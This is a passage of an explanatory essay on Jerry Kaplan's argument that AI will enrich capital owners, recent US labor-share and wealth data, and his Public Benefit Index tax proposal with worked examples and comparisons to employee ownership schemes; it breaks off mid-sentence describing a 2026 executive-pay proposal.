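# Jerry Kaplan on AI, Inequality and the Public Benefit Index

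## Kaplan's argument that AI enriches the owners of capital

Jerry Kaplan is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work and wealth. He earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, did research at Stanford and then spent about three decades starting companies. Stanford FSI's *Jerry Kaplan* lists four: Teknowledge, an early AI company that went public in 1986; GO Corporation, a tablet computer pioneer that he led from 1987; Onsale, an internet auction site he co-founded in 1994; and Winster, a social games site. He later returned to Stanford, where he teaches the social and economic impact of AI as an adjunct lecturer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jerry Kaplan*. His economic argument comes mainly from his book *Humans Need Not Apply* (Yale University Press, August 2015).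 He then wrote two primers, *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2024).

Kaplan argues that AI will make society much richer and that most of the new wealth will go to people who already own capital. Capital means assets that produce income, such as shares, machines, software and land. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital.

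Income is what a person receives over a year, and wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, less debts. A young surgeon with a large salary and no savings has a high income and little wealth, while a retired shareholder may have the reverse. But wealth produces income, and unspent income adds to wealth. A shift in national income from pay to profits tends to widen the gap between households, because nearly every adult can do some work for pay but many own hardly any assets.

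### The steps of the argument

Kaplan makes his case through history and anecdote, but it has a clear order:

1. AI is a faster form of automation.
2. Automation lets owners replace labor with capital.
3. The return goes to whoever paid for the machines.
4. Few people can pay.
5. Without new policy, therefore, inequality grows.

Kaplan's argument starts from the claim that AI is a natural extension of the history of automation, which he made at a New York event in January 2016 (Carnegie Council, *Humans Need Not Apply*, 2016). He gave the example of the word "calculator", which once meant a person with a skilled and well-paid job. When machines took over the work, people marvelled at their intelligence, but today nobody thinks a computer is intelligent because it adds quickly. Kaplan puts software that drives cars in the same class. Treating AI as more automation lets him use the industrial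 past as evidence about it. It also explains his impatience with fears of a robot takeover, which he thinks distract people from the question of who gets the money. He was still disputing those fears in October 2026, in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

Kaplan expected AI to bring a change comparable to the decline of farm work, but within a couple of decades instead of two centuries. He told the Carnegie Council that more than 90 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1800 and that fewer than 2 percent do now. Porchlight Books' review of *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015) gives the book's figures as 80 percent and 1.5 percent. If farm work had disappeared as fast as he expected AI to change work, Kaplan said, there would have been plenty of food and "nobody would have any money to buy it."

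In an undated talk at Google, which VoiceTube carries as a transcript, Kaplan explained that automation substitutes capital for labor. He said that machines take over the routine tasks within a job, so the remaining work needs fewer people and an opening goes unfilled, and that companies rarely replace an employee directly with a robot. He compared the duties of bricklayers with those of licensed practical nurses, who also give emotional support, and strongly implied that the bricklayers were more at risk.

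*Technology's Bifurcated Bite* (IMF, 2023) argues that the more easily machines and AI can replace workers, the more wage inequality and the owners' share of income can rise. A machine that makes a worker more useful but can't do the work alone may raise that worker's pay. Kaplan knows about such tools but mostly treats them as a less obvious cause of job losses, telling the Google audience that one person's productivity tool is "another's pink slip."

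Kaplan's first example of the return on an investment going to whoever paid for it is the Industrial Revolution, when steam-powered mills put weavers out of work and made mill owners rich. The British record fits this, at least for some decades. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* recounts that between 1800 and 1850 British workers produced far more each, but their wages did not keep up, and labor's share of national income fell.

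Kaplan's other supporting argument, which is more original, blames part of the gap between productivity and pay on who finances infrastructure. He makes it in *The Future of Work*, an undated essay that must come from around 2015, since it looks forty years ahead to "about 2055." The U.S. government put more than $300 billion into the interstate highways, and the benefits spread widely. Private parties bore most of the cost of broadband, over $1 trillion by the time he wrote, and he writes that when private parties pay, the return "should flow mainly to the investors."

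The comparison is a good argument for public investment, but weaker evidence that the people who pay for an investment receive the gains. Kaplan moves straight from the cost of broadband to the "hyper-wealthy Internet moguls", although cable and telephone companies laid most of the lines, and the moguls made their fortunes from search engines, shops and social networks that run over them. Much of the gain went to people who made good use of somebody else's investment, as trucking firms and retail chains did with the highways.

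Competition also complicates the premise, because if every mill buys the same loom, the price of cloth falls and buyers get much of the gain. Kaplan allows that AI will make life "more pleasant and cheaper", but he does not work out how much of the return goes to customers instead of owners. His premise holds better for companies that rivals cannot easily copy, such as his usual examples, Google and Facebook, than for a bakery whose rivals can buy the same automatic oven.

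Kaplan gives the least support to his claim that few people can pay for automation. In January 2016 he said that its buyers used to be factory owners and are now "the Googles of the world, the Facebooks of the world." He had come that day from a conference on AI at New York University where, by his count, five or six of the 20 speakers were billionaires. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't account for Google and Facebook being public companies, which anyone with a little money to spare can own a small part of. The claim must therefore mean that most people have too little left after living costs to own much, and testing that requires data on who holds shares.

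Kaplan's conclusion assumes no new policy. From the Great Depression until about 1970, he writes, strong unions and collective bargaining won American workers a significant share of the gains from rising productivity. Productivity kept rising after that, but wages stagnated and the profits went to owners and executives. He does not expect the market to correct this on its own, because rules and policies already influence where capital goes and who receives the return.

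Kaplan does not want to slow automation. When his host at the Carnegie Council asked whether companies should go on making robots that take people's jobs, he answered "Absolutely we should", because robots create wealth. He would leave existing fortunes alone and spread new wealth more widely as it is created, because the U.S. economy, he says, doubles about every 40 years. He uses that figure inconsistently, applying it to GDP in the essay and to household wealth and household income in talks, though a country's income can double without its assets doubling.

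### Whether workers earned the gains

Kaplan also makes a moral argument in the essay, writing that workers "aren't responsible for their own increased productivity." He says they do not work faster, harder or longer than they did 50 years ago and are no smarter, though public spending on education may have trained them better. He attributes the gains to technology, infrastructure, more efficient organization and better information. By this reasoning, a bookkeeper who uses a computer does not deserve higher pay just because it outperforms a hand-cranked adding machine by a factor of billions.

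This is partly right as a description, since the bookkeeper did not invent the computer. But employees designed it, and other employees worked out how to reorganize an office around it, so workers did much of what Kaplan credits to technology and organization. He expects "smart engineers" to grow very rich from AI. Training also counts as a contribution by workers, whoever paid for it, because a student still has to do the learning.

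Kaplan's own history contradicts the claim as an explanation of pay. Workers were no more responsible for the machines of 1950 than for those of 2000, yet by his account they shared in the gains until about 1970. His remarks about unions suggest that the cause was a change in bargaining power, not in who deserved the credit. Employers pay what it takes to hire and keep someone, whether or not that person is responsible for the higher output. A driver whose truck carries twice the load is worth more to the company that needs a driver. Barbers cut hair at much the same speed as a century ago but earn far more for it, because otherwise they would take other work.

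Owners can fail the same test, since someone who inherited shares last year did not cause any productivity either. Kaplan bases investors' claim to the gains on the money they put up. That is a reason for them to get a return, but it does little to establish how large that return should be. His argument about ownership does not need the claim, because it requires only that owners collect the gains, whether or not workers deserve them.

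### Marx and the "0 percent"

Kaplan often tells readers and audiences that Karl Marx was right. The point he takes from Marx is that workers lose the struggle between capital and labor, but he divides the two sides differently. In a passage of the book quoted by Porchlight Books, he writes that "we're all workers, even managers, doctors, and college professors", so a conflict between poorly paid workers and well-paid managers "cuts the wrong way." He sees the real contest as one between people and assets. This division is less clear than he suggests, because in the essay he names executives among the winners since 1970, and an executive's salary counts as labor income.

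Kaplan's remedy, unlike Marx's, is for society to "raise a generation of capitalists, not workers", mainly by lowering taxes for companies that score well on a Public Benefit Index, which measures how widely each company is owned.

Kaplan also warns in the book that although the so-called 1 percent may benefit from present trends, it could shrink to "the 0 percent" without precautions about "who—or what—may own assets." Corporations are already legal persons with certain rights and responsibilities, and getAbstract's *Humans Need Not Apply*, a summary of the book, describes a future in which "artificial persons" hold assets. In a December 2016 talk, the Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Kaplan said that society would probably grant robots some notion of personhood as a matter of expediency. A fleet of driverless taxis that owned itself, for example, would collect fares,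 pay for repairs, buy more taxis and accumulate money that no human could claim. If enough of the economy worked this way, Kaplan writes, it would be "motoring on without us."

Corporations today do not work like this, because their shareholders can ultimately claim the money. For the 1 percent to become the 0 percent, the law would have to let a machine hold property that no person could ultimately claim, and legislatures can refuse to allow that. Kaplan told the December audience that he was not worried about robots "buying up all the prime real estate in Manhattan." This is compatible with his book, where the problem comes from legal title and would not require a machine to want anything. Still, the scenario is the most speculative part of his case, and the rest does not depend on it.

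### Whether the argument needs mass unemployment

Kaplan appears to contradict himself about whether AI will leave people with work. In the book he writes that the wealthy will need "few, if any, people to work for them," but five months after it came out he told the Carnegie Council that "there are going to be plenty of jobs."

In January 2016 Kaplan also warned that automation could put a great many people out of work through structural unemployment, in which jobs exist but the people who lost theirs lack the skills for them. He said at Google that new kinds of work have always eventually appeared as society grew richer, but "the keyword there is eventually." The example of the British weavers suggests that this can take a long time.

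The two statements also conflict less if they concern different kinds of work. Owners may need few people to produce goods but still want to pay people to grow prize orchids, play in orchestras or coach tennis, which are all Kaplan's examples. At Google, he projected that the average American household would earn $200,000 a year in 80 years and might want fresh flowers every day.

But average household income can double while most households' incomes stay the same. If the gains go to a small group of owners, as Kaplan argues, then the jobs of the new florists and tennis coaches depend on what those owners choose to spend. His optimism about jobs assumes broad prosperity, which he says will not come about without new policy.

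His wording also changed. The book names "persistent unemployment and increasing income inequality" as the two great scourges of the modern developed world. The abstract for an April 2016 talk, Stanford CDDRL's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Stability* (2016), instead names "volatile labor markets and income inequality."

This barely weakens the ownership argument. Suppose a hypothetical economy has a national income of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Automation doubles the total to 200 and everyone keeps a job, but the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent. Workers now get 100, two-thirds more than before, while owners also get 100, two and a half times what they had. The gap between people who live on wages and people who live on assets has widened, even though pay has risen and nobody has lost a job.

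Kaplan's argument depends on labor's share of income falling and on ownership of capital staying in few hands. It does not require mass unemployment, though that would make the outcome much worse. A household with no wage and no assets is poor, not just less wealthy than others. Kaplan agrees that automation has always created new jobs, and this does not rebut his argument about ownership.

### His statements since the book

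In December 2016, Kaplan told the Carnegie Council that labor markets are "very resilient" and that how the growing wealth is distributed is a "different issue and very important issue."

Kaplan (2024) is more hopeful in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a book about AI that produces text, images and software. He still warns that the benefits "may ultimately accrue primarily to the rich", a possibility that the Commonwealth Club's *Jerry Kaplan*, a notice for his talk on the book, raised as a question. But in the introduction he predicts that free or cheap open-source systems will perform about as well as those of the big technology companies, so fears of a few companies controlling AI will prove unwarranted. He also expects AI to help weaker performers catch up with experts, which may narrow differences in pay and reduce income inequality.

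His publicity for the book had the same tone. In January 2024, he advised readers to treat generative AI as a career aid, not a threat to their livelihoods, according to Publishers Weekly's *Generative AI Will Save Us, Not Destroy Us* (2024). In an undated interview, Huawei's *This is gonna change everything*, he said AI has the potential to eliminate poverty.

The prediction about pay can be reconciled with the 2015 argument. The pay gap between novices and experts can narrow while the share of income going to all workers shrinks. This could happen if a novice with AI does an expert's work for less pay and the employer keeps the difference.

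Open-source AI is the more serious challenge because Kaplan's argument assumes that few people can afford the machine, and open source lowers its price. But earning money from a free model still takes computers and a business, which are both capital. Kaplan also does not expect the big companies to lose their place. He predicts that they will give their systems away, hoping to profit from the unpaid labor of engineers around the world.

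## What recent evidence says about who gains from AI

US workers now get the smallest share of income on record, as one would expect from Kaplan's argument. AI's part in the decline is much less clear, because most of it came before companies could buy anything like today's AI.

### Income is moving from labor to capital

The US labor share, the portion of output that goes to workers, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the latest official figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This figure covers businesses outside farming, counts benefits as well as pay, and is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to a chart by Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american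 workers*. It has therefore fallen about 11 percentage points since 2000. If workers received the same share of today's output as they did in 2000, their pay and benefits would be about a fifth higher.

The decline continued in the third quarter, when the share was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point) below its level a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The Commerce Department's measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, is lower. By that measure, workers received 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

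Owners did much better than workers. In the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose 2.2 percent while hourly pay, after inflation, fell 0.1 percent. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8 percent. Corporate margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP, according to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026). But some of the weakness in real pay came from oil prices, which Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) identifies as the source of recent inflation. An oil shock can hold down real pay for a year even if machines replace no workers.

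Changes in the way businesses record income may also explain some of the long decline in the labor share, but economists disagree about how much, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). A dentist who owns her practice, for example, may be able to take part of her earnings as profit instead of salary. The measured labor share can then fall although she does the same work for the same money. In a speech at Yale in November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), said that such changes explain part of the fall but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The evidence therefore supports Kaplan's claim that income is moving from workers to owners, at least in the United States.

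### How much of the shift AI has caused

The timing of the fall in the labor share counts against AI as its main cause. The share began to fall in 2001, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. It had already lost roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 percentage points by November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public.

Barr listed three explanations from the research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competing companies, and weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds globalization. Kaplan's argument relies mainly on technology, though he also gives the decline of unions a large role in his history of the period since 1970.

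Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. According to Shopifreaks, Daco attributes the gains to a decade of automation, capital spending, and slower hiring by companies that had overstaffed after the pandemic. This challenges headlines about AI more than it challenges Kaplan, who treats AI as the latest stage of automation. In 2015 he described something close to a decade in which machines raised output and pay lagged behind. The overstaffing explanation does count against Kaplan, because companies can only work off surplus staff once.

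Kaplan also expected AI to change work much faster than earlier machines did, but productivity figures do not yet show this. Output per hour has grown 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but only equal to the average since 1947. Growth rose to an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but it was 1.4 percent the quarter before, and a single quarter is weak evidence. In manufacturing, which has used robots for decades, third-quarter growth was only 0.3 percent.

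However, the labor share has fallen faster since the pandemic, and Barr called the drop over the past year particularly steep. Businesses were adopting AI quickly in the same period, but oil prices and slow hiring can explain some of the drop. It is not yet clear how much of the recent fall AI has caused.

The economist Paul Krugman comes close to Kaplan's view that the real contest is between people and assets. He argues that unequal earnings drove the rise in inequality between 1980 and 2000, but that a growing share of the rewards has since gone to a small group living mainly off what it owns. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recalls that the economist David Ricardo dismissed fears about machinery in 1819 but had changed his mind by 1821. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that today's inequality will magnify the harm from AI, and asks readers to imagine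 AI arriving instead in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when incomes and wealth were far more equal.

In a later post, *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), Krugman expects AI to slow wage growth but probably not to cause mass unemployment. Slower wage growth would be enough to support Kaplan's ownership argument, but this forecast is not evidence that AI has already slowed wage growth.

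### Who owns the capital

For Kaplan's claim that few people can pay for automation, the Federal Reserve has much better evidence than his conference anecdote. Its 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances came out in October 2026. EconoTimes reports these figures from the survey and from Barr's speech:

| US households | Share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Richest 0.1 percent | One-sixth |
| Richest 1 percent | About a third |
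| Richest 10 percent | Nearly three-quarters |
| Poorest half | About 2 percent |

The richest 10 percent include the richest 1 percent, who hold nearly $60 trillion in wealth. A household needs $16.3 million to be in the top 1 percent, while the median household has $215,000.

The Federal Reserve's other main source, the Distributional Financial Accounts, gives a lower figure for the richest tenth of households. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) used the accounts to put their share of wealth at 59 percent. Both sources put the share above half, and part of the gap between them probably comes from traditional pensions, which the accounts count as wealth and the survey's usual measure leaves out.

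Share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general. The 40 percent of households between the middle and the top tenth hold only 17 percent of publicly traded stock by value. The poorest half have little wealth, so most of the remaining 83 percent must belong to the richest tenth. If AI raised all share prices by the same percentage, the average household in the richest tenth would gain nearly 20 times as much as the average household in the middle group.

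This supports Kaplan's claim that a small group owns most of the capital. His suggestion that other people cannot afford any is only partly right. In a separate Federal Reserve survey for 2025, 31 percent of respondents lacked the cash for an emergency expense of $500 or more, and they could not afford to buy shares. But households in the middle of the distribution do have capital. Much of it is in their homes, and AI does little to make those more valuable. Barr said that housing has grown in value more slowly than business equity.

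The survey cannot show that AI caused the concentration, which is much older. Barr did say that the 400 richest Americans' share of wealth rose from 3 percent in 2022 to roughly 4 percent, but he called this a rough estimate combining the survey with *Forbes* magazine's list of the rich.

### What investors gained before Anthropic went public

Small investors can buy shares in public companies, but much of the gain can come before a company goes public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was founded in 2021 and went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

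By these figures, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price and sold only about 5 percent of itself. Its founders, employees and private investors already held nearly all the rest. That value had built up over five years in which ordinary savers could not buy shares directly. They could invest indirectly through Amazon and Google, public companies that had invested in Anthropic, but a share in either is mostly a stake in other businesses.

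The public still got some of the gains. By December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Someone who bought at the first day's closing price would have gained about 24 percent in two weeks. Anthropic is one of the great successes of the AI boom, and early investors in less successful companies can lose all their money. The offering therefore shows how large early gains can be, but not what a typical private investor earns.

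### What users and workers gain

Users gain when a tool is worth more to them than it costs, which depends on competition. Barr said in his Yale speech that if companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with widely shared gains (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). IANS's *US* (2026) reports that competition has so far kept access relatively broad.

In the July speech, Barr drew on a 2025 paper by economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra to explain why a few companies could come to dominate AI. Large developers have more data and computing power, which make their models better, and they can use those models to speed up work on the next ones. A company that gets ahead may therefore pull further ahead, and could then charge more.

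Households cannot yet see the benefit of AI in their cost of living. Hourly pay rose 3.7 percent in the year to the second quarter, and consumer prices rose slightly more. But price indexes capture the value of a free chatbot poorly, so users may still have gained. The evidence contradicts a strict reading of Kaplan's premise, in which investors collect the whole return, but it does not yet show how the return is divided between investors and users.

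Workers can also gain if AI lets them produce more. The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested this in 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, who did short writing assignments typical of their jobs. Everyone did the first assignment unaided, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. AI cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. Those who had done worst on the first assignment improved the most.

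Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern in an actual workplace. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), they studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those who did not. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained the most.

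Both results support Kaplan's more hopeful prediction from 2024, that AI will help weaker performers catch up. But they don't show who keeps the gain, because higher output benefits a worker only if the employer pays more for it or the work becomes easier. Across the economy, real hourly pay has been flat while productivity has grown, so workers have little reason to assume that employers will share the gain.

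The catching up also happens only among people who use AI. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. AI could narrow the gap between good and mediocre analysts while widening the gap between analysts and warehouse workers.

In July, Barr found little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, and he said much the same in November. He did see signs that AI is replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, citing among other sources a March 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. These findings contradict the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but they cannot rule it out in the future.

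Barr's evidence for new kinds of work is weaker. He repeated an estimate from a LinkedIn post that 12 million Americans earn a living as full-time social media influencers. That would be about one in 14 Americans with a job, which is hard to believe.

AI's effect on high earners is less certain. Branko Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, and the historian Nils Gilman discuss it in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (September 2026). Barr noted that better-paid workers are much more exposed to generative AI, which can do or assist with more of their tasks. This exposure could raise or lower their pay. If their pay falls, pay will become more equal among workers, but the gap between workers and owners will grow. High earners who inherit nothing would then find it harder to become owners, because they usually have to buy their first shares out of their pay.

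## The Public Benefit Index and how it would work

Kaplan's main remedy, the Public Benefit Index (PBI), would give companies a financial reason to have many owners. The more widely a company was owned, the better its score and the lower its tax rate would be. In a book passage quoted by Porchlight Books, Kaplan calls the index an "objective, government certified measure of corporate ownership." The publisher's announcement, also carried by Porchlight, describes the tax as progressive, though its rate would rise with the concentration of ownership rather than with income, as in an ordinary progressive tax.

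The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2015) carries *The Economist*'s review of the book, which explains that the aim is to share out the gains from companies that use AI to make a lot of money but employ few people. None of these accounts gives the formula, the scale or the size of the tax break, or confirms whether Kaplan bases the index on the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The Gini coefficient is an obvious candidate and shows how such an index could work.

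### A worked example

This is an illustration, not Kaplan's own formula. Suppose a country has ten citizens and one company. The Gini coefficient, G, is the average gap between citizens' stakes divided by twice the average stake. The average gap is taken over 100 comparisons, because each citizen's stake is compared with all ten stakes, including their own.

Suppose one citizen owns 55 percent of the company and the other nine own 5 percent each. Eighteen of the 100 comparisons have a gap of 50 percentage points and the rest have none, so the average gap is 9 points. Dividing 9 by 20, which is twice the average stake of 10 percent, gives a G of 0.45.

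With only ten people G cannot rise above 0.9, so the formula multiplies it by 10/9 to use the whole scale:

score = 100 × (1 − G × 10/9)

Suppose also that the tax rate falls evenly from 25 percent at a score of 0 to 15 percent at a score of 100, and that the company makes a profit of $1 billion.

| Who owns the company | G | Score | Tax rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One citizen owns everything | 0.90 | 0 | 25% | $250 million |
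| One owns 55%, nine own 5% each | 0.45 | 50 | 20% | $200 million |
| Ten own 10% each | 0 | 100 | 15% | $150 million |

The citizen with 55 percent can outvote everybody else, yet the company scores 50. If five citizens owned 20 percent each and five owned nothing, nobody would have a majority, but the score would be only 44. This kind of score depends on how the profits are divided among citizens and is a poor guide to who runs the company.

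The example also shows that a tax break can do little to make owners give shares away. The sole owner starts with $750 million a year after tax. If she gives 5 percent to each of the other nine citizens, she keeps 55 percent of $800 million, which is $440 million. She gives up $310 million a year so that the company can save $50 million in tax. Even a tax rate of zero would leave her worse off, with $550 million.

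The result is different if the owner sells shares. The lower tax raises the company's after-tax profit by nearly 7 percent, and if buyers pay a price that reflects this, she receives the whole increase in value. The incentive could therefore persuade owners to sell to more people, but those people would need money to buy the shares.

### How the index differs from similar schemes

A public benefit corporation, despite the similar name, is a legal form. Its charter must name a public benefit that the company will pursue, and one founder can own all of it. Delaware adopted the form in 2013 and had more than 1,000 such companies by 2018, when the Progressive Policy Institute's *Tax Cuts for the Companies That Deserve It* proposed reserving the lowest corporate tax rate for benefit corporations and for companies that reinvest their gains in their workers. That plan bases the tax rate on a company's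 conduct or legal form. Kaplan's bases it on how widely the company is owned, so a cigarette maker with millions of small owners would pay a lower rate than a vaccine maker with one owner.

Employee share plans spread ownership among a company's own workers. In the American employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, a trust uses the company's profits to buy shares and pays the benefits to workers as retirement income. The labor economist Richard Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, reports that 15.5 million Americans worked for companies with ESOPs or similar plans in 2015, and that employees owned about a fifth of those companies by value.

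In a state-owned fund, the government owns the shares and decides what citizens get from them. Norway's fund was worth about $193,000 per person in 2017, but the government uses it mainly for public spending. Alaska's fund pays every resident a yearly dividend, which ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008. In 2016 the governor vetoed half of the payment to reduce a budget deficit. A governor could not do this to dividends on shares that residents owned themselves. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI proposed a nationally managed fund of this type in 2026, with AI companies supplying part of the initial money.

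### Hard cases

To calculate a company's score, a government would have to count all citizens, including those who own nothing. If it compared only shareholders with one another, a company whose two founders each owned half would look perfectly equal and score 100.

But then nearly every company in a large country would score close to zero. Suppose there are 250 million adults and one million of them own equal shares of a company. Under the formula above, adjusted for the larger population, the company scores 0.4 out of 100 and saves $400,000 in tax on a profit of $1 billion. A company owned equally by its 1,000 workers scores practically nothing. To give companies a real incentive, the government would have to rank them against one another or use a scale that rises steeply over the first few million owners.

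A plain count of shareholders would avoid this problem, but a company could easily cheat it by sending one share to each of a million customers. The Gini coefficient is harder to manipulate because it depends on how much each person owns.

Funds make it harder to count a company's owners. The share of publicly traded US stock in taxable accounts has fallen from 81 percent to 28 percent, according to Tax Notes (2024), and foreign investors, retirement accounts and other tax-exempt holders now own most of the stock. If the government treated each fund as one owner, a company owned by millions of savers could appear to belong to a few institutions. The government would need to trace each share to its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately gains from it. This is laborious but feasible for an ordinary retirement account, where the saver gains or loses with the market.

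It is less clear who benefits from the shares in a traditional pension fund, because the worker is promised a fixed income. If the shares do well, the employer may be able to pay less into the fund, so part of the gain goes to the employer's own shareholders.

Index funds raise another difficulty. A fund that tracks the whole market holds large companies in proportion to their size, so its savers own about the same fraction of each one. As more people invest this way, companies' scores become more alike, and managers can do less to improve their own company's score.

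A company's score could depend heavily on how the government counts foreign owners. Suppose a foreign investor buys half of the company in the ten-citizen example and each citizen owns 5 percent. If the government leaves out foreigners, the company scores 100, although half of the benefit from its tax cut goes abroad. If it counts the investor as an eleventh person, the score is 55. A state-owned fund raises a similar problem, because a fully nationalized company gets a perfect score if every citizen counts as an equal owner of the government's shares.

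Founders can also sell most of a company and still control it. The law professor Choi (2018) recounts that when Google first offered shares to the public in 2004, its two founders and its chief executive were to have shares with ten votes each, while the public got one vote per share. A group that owns a tenth of a company through such ten-vote shares has about 53 percent of the votes. Unequal votes matter less for Kaplan's purpose because every share can earn the same dividend. But whoever controls a company decides how much it pays out and how much its executives earn. A government could calculate a second score from votes and use the lower of the two.

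Start-ups are a more serious problem for the plan. Founders and early investors usually divide up a company's ownership before it makes a profit, when a lower tax rate on profits saves it nothing. The prospect of a future tax cut might influence them a little. But Anthropic's private owners had already collected most of the company's value by the time the public could buy in, and a tax break that starts only when a company becomes profitable would come too late to change who made those early gains.

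Companies that already have many owners would receive the tax cut without changing anything. A company that scores 50 on the day the law takes effect would save $50 million a year on a profit of $1 billion, and the savings would go to its current shareholders, who in the United States are mostly well off. The government could reward only companies that improve their scores, but then owners might concentrate their shares beforehand, and companies that spread ownership early would get nothing. It could also raise the top tax rate enough to recover the lost revenue, which would at least make companies with concentrated ownership pay for the tax cut.

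### How people without savings would get shares

The tax break works better on sales than on gifts, so it could leave out the people Kaplan most wants to reach. To include them, he also proposes using Social Security, the US public pension, which workers pay for through a tax on wages. People would choose the companies in which the government invested some of their Social Security money, according to *The Economist*'s review in the Minnesota Star Tribune. A cleaner with no savings pays this tax too, so she could become a shareholder without saving more of her pay. If millions of workers chose the same company, its score would probably rise, which would give companies a reason to seek small investors.

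Today's workers pay for today's pensions, so if some of their tax buys shares, the government has to borrow, raise another tax or cut what retirees get. President George W. Bush tried to privatize part of Social Security in 2005 and failed, for economic and political reasons, Freeman writes. Sweden had more success a decade earlier because it left existing benefits alone and added a 2.5 percent surcharge, which workers had to invest in private funds.

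Kaplan would have people choose individual companies, rather than funds as in Sweden. That gives companies more reason to court them, but it is riskier for the worker, who may pick a single well-known company that then collapses. Freeman also points out that people can draw on retirement accounts only once they retire. If AI holds down a worker's pay when she is 35, she cannot use her shares to cover the rent until her sixties.

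The measure does even less for people who earn no wages, because they pay no wage tax. In his essay, Kaplan makes the broader suggestion of offering every citizen low-interest or interest-free loans to buy capital.

### Worker ownership as an alternative

Freeman reaches nearly the same diagnosis as Kaplan by a different route. He starts from comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to give each task to whoever can do it at the lowest relative cost. Even if machines became better than people at everything, companies would still hire people for the tasks that people did more cheaply. So jobs would remain, but the pay could be poor. He sums up the consequences in three "laws of robo-economics":

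1. Robots become better substitutes for people over time.
2. Their cost falls, which pushes down wages wherever they compete with people.
3. The effect on incomes depends on who owns them.

*Who owns the robots rules the world*, a shorter version in IZA World of Labor, concludes that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them. Freeman would start with employees' own companies, and soon, while employers still need workers' help to introduce the machines.

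One advantage of his approach over Kaplan's is that companies have tried it. O'Boyle and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and company performance. That accounts for well under 1 percent of the differences in performance between companies, but it suggests that spreading ownership does not harm performance. In surveys between 2002 and 2014, 2.3 percent of workers with a stake in their company reported a layoff, compared with 9.9 percent of workers without one. Some of this gap may exist because stable companies are more likely to offer shares.

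Owning shares in their employer adds modestly to workers' income. In 2014, the median worker with such shares held $10,000 worth, equal to 23 percent of salary. If those shares rose 5 percent in a year, the gain would equal a pay rise of about 1 percent. Freeman estimates that extending share ownership and profit-sharing to more workers might add around 5 percent to median income, and he accepts that this would not offset a large shift of income to machines. Larger stakes would pay more but also expose workers to losing their jobs and savings together. He cites an estimate that people should keep no more than 10 to 15 percent of their assets in their own employer, though he thinks this may be too cautious.

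For these reasons Freeman also wants pension funds and state-owned funds to hold more shares for workers and citizens. This brings him closer to Kaplan, whose PBI has a clear advantage over employee ownership because it would give companies a reason to look for owners outside their workforce. An employee share plan at a highly automated company with 200 employees can enrich only those 200.

A proposal from August 2026 returns to the workforce. James McRitchie (2026), in *From Executive Pay Restraint to Shared Capital*, published a draft on his corporate governance website and asked readers for comments. It is not a bill. US law stops a public company from deducting more than $1 million a year of a top executive's pay from its taxable profit. McRitchie would create a "safe harbor", an exemption for companies that meet set conditions, and would let them deduct executives' pay in shares above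 that limit. The main conditions are:

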